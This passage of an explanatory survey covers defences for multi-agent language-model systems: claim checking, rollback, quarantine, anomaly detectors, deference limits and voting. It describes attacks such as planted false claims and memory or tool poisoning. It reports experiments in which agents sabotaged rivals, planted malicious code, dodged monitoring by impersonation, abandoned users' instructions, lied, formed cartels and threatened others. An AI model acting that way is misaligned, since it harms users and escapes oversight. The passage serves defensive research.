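| Its messages | copies that nobody has read yet | the count in the plan and in other agents' drafts |
| Files and memories | later readers picking up the count | an agent that may misread the next table |

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the threat as moving from bad messages to bad agents to bad shared state. It warns that shared memory makes rollback much harder than with a single agent.

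In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, agents often continued unsafe work they had inherited, so removing the agent that began the work is not enough. In 60 trials with one model, they cut the inherited history short at different points. The model did harm in 6 of the 22 trials where the history ended with a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a clean-up should begin with pending actions, such as a drafted offer that only needs sending.

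Delay makes the clean-up larger, as Xie and colleagues found when they postponed a correction and contaminated work piled up in the meantime.

### Checking each claim before it spreads

The defence that Xie and colleagues built isolates claims and leaves the agents connected. Their software sits between the agents and intercepts each message before anyone reads it:

1. It splits the message into single claims that someone could check separately.
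2. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims, called the lineage graph, which also stores where claims came from and how they depend on one another.
3. It marks a claim green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
4. It verifies some or all of the yellow claims by searching for outside evidence, which a language model then judges. A yellow claim may turn green or red, or stay yellow.
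5. If any claim is red, it blocks the message and sends it back with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Otherwise it passes the message on, with a warning on any claim that is still yellow.

After a set number of failed rewrites, the software drops the red claims and lets the rest through, so one persistent sender can't hold up the team.

The defence has three settings. Strict verifies every yellow claim, Balanced verifies only those from hubs, and Speed verifies none and relies on the warnings. In the warehouse, the first report of 40,000 parcels a week would be yellow because the team has confirmed nothing about parcels. Under Strict, the defence would look for evidence at once. Under Balanced, because the first agent is not a hub, it would pass the claim on with a warning and check it when the orchestrator repeated it. Under Speed, the team would be safe only if the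 agents heeded the warning.

### What the checks achieved

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on three frameworks with tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. They planted one false claim in each run, sometimes stated bluntly and sometimes presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared the defence with three others. In self-review, each agent rereads its own message before sending it. AGrail replaces a whole message with a placeholder if it seems unsafe. The control-flow guard restricts which agent may act after which.

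| Defence | Runs that avoided infection | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost.)

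Self-review prevented infection in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the framework, when the claim was blunt, but in at most 19% when the claim was presented as policy or a security fix. AGrail and the control-flow guard prevented many infections but usually blocked the agents' work too. The main argument for isolating single claims is that the rest of the message can still reach the agents that need it.

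Strict used nearly twice as many tokens as Balanced and produced one or two more good runs in a hundred. Speed used more tokens than self-review in runs that ended safely, the only runs the token figures cover. If failed runs used as many tokens as safe ones, and the team could identify and had to repeat them, self-review would use about 40,000 tokens per usable result and Speed about 24,000.

Detection without blocking did almost nothing to prevent infection. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that blocks messages and sends them back, 3.1% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The difference is well within the variation between runs. The checks still used 34,991 tokens, nearly five times as many as an undefended run.

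The defence worked less well on LangGraph, which arranges agents in a star. When the claim was presented as a security fix, each of the three settings avoided infection in only 76.7% of runs, compared with 96.7% to 100% on the other two frameworks. When it was presented as company policy, Speed avoided infection in 58.3% of runs, and Strict did no better than Balanced. A star may be harder to protect because a claim that gets past the check at the hub can reach every worker. But the defence tests included only one star-shaped framework, so the cause could also be something else about LangGraph.

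Fitting the spread model to these runs suggests that the defence mostly slows a false claim rather than stopping it. On LangGraph, Speed cut the adoption rate β from 0.42 to 0.07, but the fitted correction rate δ was zero, so a small error would still grow by about 12% a round, compared with 65% without the defence. The slower growth reduced final coverage from 80% to 18%, but the claim would have more time to spread in a longer job.

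The lineage graph can also go wrong. In a separate test, the small model that makes the first comparison marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green, while GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, marked 20.5% green. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test set of only about 50 claims. Marking a false claim green is worse than an ordinary error because the software then uses that claim to judge others. If the team had confirmed 40,000 parcels a week, the trade article's lower count would be marked red, and the agent that found it would have to rewrite its message.

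The verifier also used a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, but the warehouse team may have no source for its parcel count except the table that the first agent misread.

### Undoing work that others have built on

Xie and colleagues use "rollback" to mean sending a message back to its author before anyone else has used the claim. Undoing finished work is harder. The team could restore every file to the last copy from before the misreading, but that would also delete good work, such as the rents an agent had collected for the lease comparison. A selective rollback would keep the rents and redo only the work that depended on the parcel count, but the team would need a record of what each piece of work depended on.

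*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates selective rollback. The software draws a graph with one point for each agent in each round and arrows for the messages each agent used. A small language model starts from the most suspicious points and follows the arrows to map the region that may be infected. A second model then judges which points in that region are harmful. Harmful points with no harmful point before them count as sources. The software repairs only the sources, for example by cleaning a memory entry or running a tool again, and then reruns, in their original order, the later steps that depended on them.

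To find out what repair adds, Yan and colleagues also tried a version that simply cut off the infected parts. These are the shares of tasks that the defence protected in teams with random links:

| Route of the attack | No defence | Cutting off | Repair and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Quarantine accounts for most of the gain, and repair adds another 7 to 10 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to quarantine removing useful information along with the harmful. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the small model was trained on simulated attacks whose true path was known. An agent's accidental misreading might be harder to trace than these attacks.

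A rerun can also repeat the error, because the same agent reading the same table may well make the same mistake. OpenAI's agents similarly built a new message board within days of losing the old one. Someone has to fix the cause before the rerun, perhaps by giving the table to a different model.

Rollback also cannot undo anything outside the team's control. Restoring the plan does not withdraw an offer already sent to a landlord, who may refuse to release the company. Rollback therefore works best alongside a breaker that blocks irreversible steps.

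### Finding the faulty agent

Quarantining an agent requires knowing which one is at fault. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects odd patterns in the graph of who said what to whom. It converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent the messages' meaning. A neural network trained on labelled attacks then uses the numbers for an agent and its neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is compromised. The software cuts a suspect's outgoing links, so the agent can still receive messages from the others but can't send them any.

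In a group of 65 agents, 51% were giving malicious or wrong answers after three rounds without the defence, compared with 12% with it. The network had trained only on groups of eight, so the method can work in larger groups without new training. In a test of attacks through memory, its accuracy in recognising compromised agents was mostly above 75%. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defence increased the share of agents compromised through tools in all four structures, including from 17% to 25% in a star. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time the software identifies an attacker.

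A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the detector G-Safeguard on attacks through prompts and tested it on attacks through memory. Its score fell from about 95 to about 60, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Their own detector learns only from normal behaviour and artificial distortions of it, and looks for agents whose messages differ most from the other agents' messages. It scored 73 to 79.

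BlindGuard always flagged the three most suspicious agents, because every test had exactly three compromised ones. The warehouse team has only one faulty agent, so flagging three would isolate at least two healthy agents and leave too few to do the work.

CASPIAN, a detector by Venkatesh and colleagues that measures influence between agents, also identifies the agent that started the cascade. It selects the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the warning signs first appear. Across two sets of tests and three frameworks, this agent was the source in 73% to 86% of successful cascades. A system that automatically isolated the selected agent would therefore isolate the wrong one in 14% to 27% of these cascades. CASPIAN is also designed to identify the agent that relays the influence and the one that amplifies it most, but it got all three roles right in only 33% to 51% of cases.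 Relays are hard to distinguish from hubs that normally carry a lot of traffic.

### Why most isolated agents may be healthy

If faults are rare, most of the agents a detector flags may be healthy, just as most of a circuit breaker's alarms may be false. Suppose 10 agents in 1,000 are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. Isolating every flagged agent would remove 9 faulty agents and about 20 healthy ones, and leave one faulty agent running.

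| Healthy agents wrongly flagged | Faulty agents isolated | Healthy agents isolated | Healthy share of those isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 2% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 10 faulty agents would isolate twice as many healthy agents as faulty ones if it still flagged 2% of the healthy ones.

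A group of 1,000 agents can lose 29 and still keep up with its work if agents can take over one another's tasks and each was busy no more than about 97% of the time beforehand. The losses grow if the detector runs after every round and isolated agents are never released. If its errors are independent between rounds, ten rounds would isolate about 181 of the 990 healthy agents. A real detector would probably flag many of the same agents each time, so it would isolate fewer in total but affect the same ones repeatedly.

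Direct evidence that wrongly isolating healthy agents causes harm is hard to find. Yan and colleagues tested AgentXposed, which expels agents that it judges malicious. On mathematics problems, AgentXposed increased the share of compromised agents in all four structures, reaching 43% in a tree, compared with 23% without it. Expelling healthy agents could explain the increase, but there may be another cause, because the Challenger and the Inspector, the two remedies that worked well for Huang and colleagues, produced similar increases in the same test without expelling any agents.

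### When isolation fails or backfires

If the suspect is the orchestrator of a star-shaped team, isolating it cuts every agent off from every other and halts the whole team. Leaving it connected lets its errors reach everyone. A standby orchestrator could take over, but if it reads the shared plan to catch up, it will adopt the wrong parcel count too. It would have to start from a copy of the plan made before the fault. Checking the orchestrator's messages claim by claim is less drastic, and the Balanced setting already concentrates its checks there.

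Isolation can also turn on the one agent that is right. By evening nine of the ten warehouse agents rely on 40,000 parcels a week. Suppose the tenth, which found the trade article, insists on 40,000 a month. BlindGuard's suspicion score is the negative of an agent's average similarity to the whole group. If agents that agree have a similarity of 1 and agents that disagree have 0.2, the averages are:

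Each of the nine: (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.92

The dissenter: (1 × 1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28

By this calculation, the tenth agent is by far the most suspicious because it disagrees with the other nine. The calculation uses no information about the parcels, so the result would be the same if the nine were right and the tenth wrong. Isolating the tenth agent would also remove the team's only evidence of the mistake.

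Miao and colleagues reduce this danger by running the detector right after the agents give their first answers, before those answers spread and while the faulty agent is still likely to be the outlier. A later check is more likely to protect the false consensus. Comparing claims with outside evidence avoids the problem as long as the evidence is sound.

Isolating agents does not help against a common-cause failure, because no agent looks different from the others. If the company's own table had been wrong, the right response would have been to quarantine the table. When the common cause is the model, the group may have to stop using that model.

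Replacing agents can create a shared fault. *INFA-Guard* (2026) separates the original attackers from the agents they have infected. It keeps the infected agents and corrects their replies, but replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including its role, memory and tools. This preserves the links between agents, so correct information can keep flowing. But if the copied agent has a hidden weakness, the copy will share it. The copy may also be poor at the replaced agent's job, for example if an agent that prices lorries now has to look up parcels.

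### Who should isolate and release agents

The orchestrator sees more of the work than any other agent, but it may be the suspected agent or have already accepted the false claim. A vote among the agents would favour the false claim if most of them had accepted it. An outside person is more independent but may be slow to notice a problem, as OpenAI's staff were in July. If any agent can have another isolated, a faulty one could isolate the agents that challenge it.

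One option is to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Software could hold a suspect agent's messages for a few minutes without approval, but expelling the agent or deleting its files would need approval from a person, or from an agent that has checked the evidence for itself. The reviewer should be able to read the held messages, so that an honest dissenter can still reach someone. The lineage graph would help the reviewer because it shows where a disputed claim came from and which other claims depend on it.

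Releasing an agent from quarantine is harder to get right. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the software uses each round to decide which links to cut in the next, so an agent that stops looking suspicious would regain its links automatically. That works for an agent that had only picked up a false claim and has since dropped it, but one with a lasting weakness may look normal until the next difficult table. A short test isn't much of a safeguard either, since an agent that misreads one table in twenty has about a 60% chance of reading ten in a row correctly. The warehouse team could let the first agent back but require a second reading of every figure it reports, which would mean doing that part of the work twice.

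## Limits on how far agents defer

A deference limit caps or sets conditions on how much one agent's claim or request may influence another agent. It applies when an agent reads a colleague's message and decides what to do with it, whereas circuit breakers and quarantine apply after agents have begun to spread a false claim. Deference limits weaken the argument's first premise, that cooperative agents accept much of what they hear, but they also lead to some duplicated work.

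### Returning to one's own evidence

A stubborn agent can bring a whole group to its view if the honest agents only average one another's opinions and keep no record of where they started. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model that adds such a record. In every round, each agent gives a fixed weight *e* to its own original evidence uᵢ, and divides the rest among the views it hears:

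bᵢ(t+1) = e uᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Take ten honest agents whose evidence supports the value 0, and a faulty agent that always reports 100. Each honest agent puts 20% of its weight on its evidence, 5% on the faulty agent and 75% on the honest agents, itself included. Their shared view *b* stops changing when

b = 0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.75 × b

so the group settles at 20, where without the anchor it would have gone all the way to 100. If *f* is the weight on the faulty agent, the general result is 100 × f / (e + f). With *f* at 5%:

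| Weight on own evidence | Where the group settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 83 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 45% | 10 |
| 95% | 5 |

Anchoring therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove it. The agents in the last row ignore their honest colleagues completely and still end at 5.

The result also depends on how many agents have evidence to return to. If only five of the ten do, and the other five put 95% of their weight on the honest agents, the honest agents' average settles at 33. If only one does, it settles at 71. In the warehouse team, only the agent that misread the parcel count had looked it up, so no other agent had evidence to return to. A designer would first have to give other agents the table and the time to read it.

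Anchored agents no longer reach full agreement, and an honest agent holds on to its evidence even when that evidence is bad. If one of the ten had evidence for 50 instead of 0, it would end at 33 and the others at 23, so someone would still have to choose a figure for the plan.

### Discarding extreme reports

In 2013 Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a method that lets agents ignore a faulty agent's most extreme reports. Each agent assumes that at most *F* of its contacts are faulty. It discards the *F* highest reports above its own value and the *F* lowest below it, then averages the remaining reports with its own value.

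Suppose five agents estimate the region's weekly parcels from different sources and get 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100, in thousands. The plain average is 28. An agent that holds 10 and allows for one faulty contact discards the 9 and the 100, then averages 10, 10 and 11 to get 10.3. The result would be the same if the faulty agent reported 1,000 instead of 100. The faulty agent can still shift the result, but only within the range of the honest reports. This protection depends on choosing *F* correctly. If the estimates were 9, 10, 10, 100 and 100, discarding one from each end would leave an average of 40.

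Trimming also needs a well-connected network. In a network of two five-agent teams, each agent might hear its four teammates and one agent from the other team. If one team holds 10 and the other 20, each agent discards the one outside report as extreme, and the teams never agree even though no agent is faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a condition called robustness prevents this. For any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent that hears from at least 2*F* + 1 agents outside its group, which is three for one faulty contact. Five agents that all hear one another meet this condition, but four do not.

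A star network falls far short of this condition. Each outer agent receives reports only from the orchestrator at the hub, so it discards any report that differs from its own value. This prevents a faulty orchestrator from misleading the agent, but it also prevents a sound one from correcting it.

Agents also have to report before they read one another's figures. If four agents have copied 40,000 parcels a week from the shared plan and the fifth correctly reports 9,000, trimming removes the only correct report. Trimming also can't be used on many claims, such as whether a landlord has accepted an offer, because they have no highest or lowest values to remove.

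### Agreement when an agent tells different stories

A faulty agent can also tell different colleagues different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that a group of agents exchanging ordinary messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them are faulty, so it needs at least four to tolerate one faulty agent.

Three agents are too few because an honest agent cannot tell which of the other two is lying. Suppose an orchestrator tells agent A to sign the lease and tells agent B to wait. When A asks B what it heard, B answers "wait". A would see the same messages if the orchestrator had told both to sign and B were lying.

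With a third worker, C, the honest agents can take a majority. If the orchestrator is faulty and sends "sign" to A and B but "wait" to C, the workers share the orders they received, and each counts two for signing and one for waiting. If C is faulty instead and misreports a "sign" order as "wait", A and B still outvote it. By the same formula, a team of ten can tolerate three faulty members. Unforgeable signatures reduce the number of agents needed, because B could then prove what the orchestrator had told it. Signatures help only if agents check them, and at least one agent in the July incident seems not to have done so.

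The procedure guarantees only that the agents will agree, and they can still agree on a wrong answer. The agent that misread the parcel table gave everyone the same number, so a team following the procedure perfectly would have agreed on 40,000 a week.

### Voting among agents that share a model

A vote can catch a misreading if several agents do the same task separately. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) split work into small steps, give each step to five agents, and keep the majority answer. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.116% of the time.

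The design by Patel and colleagues needs only 2*f* + 1 voters to outvote *f* wrong ones. A better justification for this number than the one they give is that a single trusted program collects all the votes, so no voter can tell different things to different voters. They justify it by treating wrong answers like crashes, but an agent that crashes sends no answer at all.

Both bounds assume that the number of faulty agents stays below a limit, which is hard to ensure when agents share a model. In a team built to survive three faulty members, a single shared flaw can cause ten to fail. Anthropic saw similar uniformity among agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do well if all cooperate but each is tempted to betray the others. The agents could talk to one another, but all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their overall rewards.

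Patel and colleagues model shared errors with a correlation ρ. With probability ρ the agents all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they err independently. If *p* is one agent's error rate and P the error rate of an independent vote, the vote goes wrong with probability

ρp + (1 − ρ)P

They estimate ρ at about 0.4 for agents on one model and 0.08 for agents from different model families. For agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the equation gives:

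| Voters | Independent errors | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Once shared errors dominate, adding voters hardly helps because the error rate can't fall below ρp, however many voters there are. Mixing model families helps much more.

Patel and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion because of an algebra error. They state that their target of 3.4 errors per million is compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.99, but with 13 voters their equation actually allows only about 0.00005. They also report reaching the target in three business applications, where the equation predicts about 4,000 errors per million at a correlation of 0.08. They work for Lyzr, an AI agent company, and an outside replication would help settle whether the reported or the predicted error rate is closer to the truth.

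The vote count can itself go wrong because the program groups answers with similar meanings. It counts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as one answer, but it might also group "40,000 parcels a month" with "40,000 parcels a week", and a language model would then choose between them.

Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, in which three language models criticised one another's answers until they agreed. This raised the score on a set of doctoral-level science questions from 46.9% to 68.2%. In contrast, the debates that Bertalanič and Fortuna studied made errors worse, perhaps because copies of one model have less new information to exchange.

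Five votes from cheap models can cost less than using a single expensive model. Patel and colleagues report a saving of 80%. Their approach suits steps with one checkable answer, such as reading a parcel count, better than judgments such as which warehouse to lease.

### Whose instructions count

Voting and trimming apply to claims, but an agent that receives a request also has to consider whether the sender has any right to make it. In the July incident, hundreds of agents received assignments from a coordinator that nobody had appointed.

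AI companies have begun to write rules on how far agents should defer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Claude should take instructions from three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Whether a party is an operator or user depends on its role in the conversation, so another AI can be either. An orchestrator counts as an operator or user for its subagents. It should treat the subagents' reports as information and is not bound by any instructions in them.

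Askell and colleagues also cover agents outside this chain, such as one negotiating for another company. Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous too, but need not do what they ask, and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then developers' instructions, then users' (OpenAI, 2025). Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it.

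| Message | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator's instruction to its subagent | ranks as an operator's or user's | ranks by the role in which the message arrives |
| A subagent's report to its orchestrator | information | no authority if it arrives as tool output |
| An assignment read on a message board | information | no authority if it arrives as tool output |

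The two companies largely agree, and under either set of rules an assignment on the July board would have carried no authority by itself. Both also leave a gap, because a message's authority depends on how the surrounding software labels it. OpenAI describes the "user" role as covering input from end users and as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If a developer's software delivers another agent's message in that role, the message ranks as a user's instruction, and the model may be unable to tell that it came from an agent.

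OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

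A written rule sets a target for training, which a model may not meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. The Spec also describes the models behind OpenAI's products, while most agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model.

### Authority passed down a chain

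Authority should not grow as one agent delegates to the next. Askell and colleagues apply this to people by letting an operator give users up to as much latitude as it has itself. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires a model to get explicit authorisation before it starts subagents. The model must also make sure that those subagents, and any they start, keep to the same limits and obey later changes, including orders to stop.

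Giving each subagent the same limits as the orchestrator can increase the total they are allowed to spend. If a company lets its orchestrator spend $5,000 and the orchestrator copies that limit to nine subagents, the subagents could spend $45,000 in total without any of them breaking the rule. The orchestrator therefore has to divide a budget among its subagents, though it can copy a ban on signing leases unchanged.

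Limits can also be lost when agents restate them. If each agent in a chain has a 5% chance of leaving out a limit when it delegates, the limit survives four handovers about 81% of the time. Software can prevent this by attaching the company's original wording to every assignment, provided that the agents can't control the software.

An agent that receives an order also needs to know who sent it. One company can verify this among its own agents, but Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing foundations that wider controls depend on.

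Some actions need confirmation even when the order seems legitimate. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the model should check with the user before taking an action that could do harm if it is unclear where the instruction came from. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, but an attacker has changed the page to say that two-factor login should be switched off. The model should still ask the user first, even though the user delegated authority to that page.

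As a simple test, an agent should ask for confirmation when the chance of error multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of asking. If a lease has a 2% chance of resting on a mistake that would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000, which easily justifies a phone call. With the same chance of error, the expected loss on a draft that would take $50 of work to redo is $1. The confirmation has to come from someone who has not relied on the same claim. OpenAI warns that if a model asks too often about trivial matters, people may get used to approving everything.

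Agents should defer more readily to requests to stop than to requests to go ahead. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be less wary of unverified instructions that ask for more caution. On the July message board, an agent following this rule could obey a stranger's HOLD but not a stranger's GO. A faulty agent could then stall a team by sending one HOLD after another, so a hold should expire unless someone with authority renews it.

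### One lying scout among four

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested how well agents judge one another without such rules. In the first, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports, but nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

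Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies, one that trusted every scout and averaged their reports, and another that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As one scout lied more often, Mythos 5, the best model, kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the ideal strategy, and their ranking was the same in all four scenarios.

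The overlap made detection possible. The warehouse team had no overlap, so even Mythos 5 would have had no contradiction to detect. The scout's lies were also crude, and an agent that lied only about the one decision that mattered would have been much harder to catch.

### One agent with the decisive fact

Anthropic's second experiment tested the reverse problem. Groups of four agents chose between two options in hiring, investment or property purchases. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one, a setup psychologists call a hidden profile. To succeed, agents had to realise that their private facts mattered and mention them, and the others had to give those facts more weight than the apparent consensus.

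Across 400 trials per model, a majority voted for the right option in about 85% of Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17% to 36% of groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The weaker groups did about as well as if they had guessed. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the right option 31% of the time.

The models could draw the right conclusion once they had the information, so the difficulty lay in sharing and using it. The success rates alone don't show whether agents kept their facts to themselves or mentioned them and were ignored. Asking each agent to list its facts before the discussion would help if they had gone unmentioned, but would do little if the other agents had ignored them.

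### Agents that would not give way

The third experiment shows what can happen when agents defer too little. Anthropic asked three agents, all running the same model, to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

Agents running every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to have its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

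Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But more capable models were not reliably more restrained, since agents running on the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

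Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how fast each version ran. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents handed over the server, which ended the sabotage, but they abandoned their users' instructions under a deal with their peers that none of those users had approved. Under the written rules, it would have been better to ask a human.

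Training agents to resist one another can also make them behave badly. Anderson describes a simulated business competition, Vending Bench Arena, in which Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training Claude to withstand adversarial agents and partly to training it on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Anderson also worries that agents hardened against manipulation may hold on to their current goals more tightly and become harder for people to correct.

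### Why one trust setting cannot fix both problems

Agents do badly in the lying scout scenario when they trust a lone source too much, and in the hidden profile scenario when they trust one too little. Anthropic concludes that adjusting only how much agents trust a lone source to fix one problem will make the other worse.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that in 100 decisions a lone agent contradicts its colleagues. In 50 of them it is lying or mistaken, and in the other 50 it has the decisive fact. If the group believes a lone agent with probability *a*, whatever it reports, the expected number of right decisions is

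50(1 − a) + 50a = 50

Every setting gives the same result. If the lone agent is wrong in 80 cases and right in 20, the best setting is never to believe it. This gives 80 right decisions but ignores all 20 honest dissenters.

A group does better if it can tell which dissenters are right. Suppose it looks at the evidence and accepts 90% of the dissenters that are right and 20% of those that are wrong. It then makes 85 right decisions in the first case and 82 in the second. The gain in the second case is small if all decisions matter equally, but the group now accepts 18 of the 20 honest dissenters, and one of them may be the agent with the trade article.

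### Conditions for trusting an agent

Human institutions make trust conditional, and Anthropic gives the examples of reputation in markets, the protection of lone witnesses in court, and peer review. Agents have few equivalents so far. Three conditions on trust between agents seem the most promising, though none of Anthropic's three experiments tested them.

The most direct limit is to require evidence with each claim. If the first warehouse agent had sent the table's heading along with the number, the second agent could have seen "parcels per month". The evidence has to lead back to the original source, because agents can fake or misread a summary. In AI Village, agents believed that a contact list existed because an empty file had a fitting name.

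Not every reader has to check. If nine agents use the parcel count and each has a 20% chance of opening the table, the probability that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. On average, the team makes 1.8 checks instead of nine. If each check independently has an 80% chance of catching the error, the team finds it with a probability of about 79%. If the nine agents share a model, the probability is lower.

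An agent that finds an error still has to persuade the majority. Under protected dissent, colleagues cannot outvote an objection that comes with new evidence. Agents could write down their facts and answers before reading anyone else's. A documented objection could then block irreversible steps until someone who had not relied on the disputed claim checked it. Huang's experiments with the Challenger, which only allowed agents to question what they received, suggest that a little encouragement can help a lot. Anthropic believes that models already understand that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but do not act on this without prompting.

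Protecting dissent lets a faulty agent obstruct the team. If each of ten agents wrongly objects to 2% of the 50 claims in a plan, the team has to investigate ten false objections. Requiring new evidence to reopen a question prevents the same objection from returning, but it does not stop an agent that keeps inventing new ones.

The remaining condition is a track record, which lets a team check less when an agent has usually been right. Building one is slow, because an agent has to pass about 300 checks without an error before a team can be 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Because language models have uneven abilities, the team also needs a separate record for each kind of task. A record may no longer apply after a company updates the model, and it is unclear whether a record should carry over to a new copy of an agent.

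### A faulty agent with a good record

A good record makes an agent's rare mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the agent that misread the parcel table has been right 99% of the time, and the agent with the trade article 80%. If their errors are independent and one of them must be right, their records give odds of 99 to 4, or about 25 to 1, in favour of the wrong number. At those odds, the disagreement may no longer prompt anyone to check the table.

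An agent that means to deceive can exploit this by answering a hundred small questions truthfully to earn the team's trust, then lying only about the lease. In a game like the lying scout's, with 15 decisions, a listener that always trusted such a scout could still be right 14 times and score 93%, which is better than Mythos 5 did against the cruder liar. That score would be misleading if the one wrong decision mattered more than the other 14 combined.

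Weighting an agent's track record by the stakes of each decision helps a little, because a hundred correct answers about office supplies then earn the agent little trust on a decision about a lease. But an agent that has a new weakness, or that an attacker recently took over, can still have an honestly earned good record at any level of stakes.

Checks on irreversible actions should therefore not depend on who supplied the figures. The warehouse team would need a second reading of the parcel table even if the first agent had never been wrong. Most of these checks will find no errors, so a company that judges them by how many they find will be tempted to drop them for its most reliable agents.
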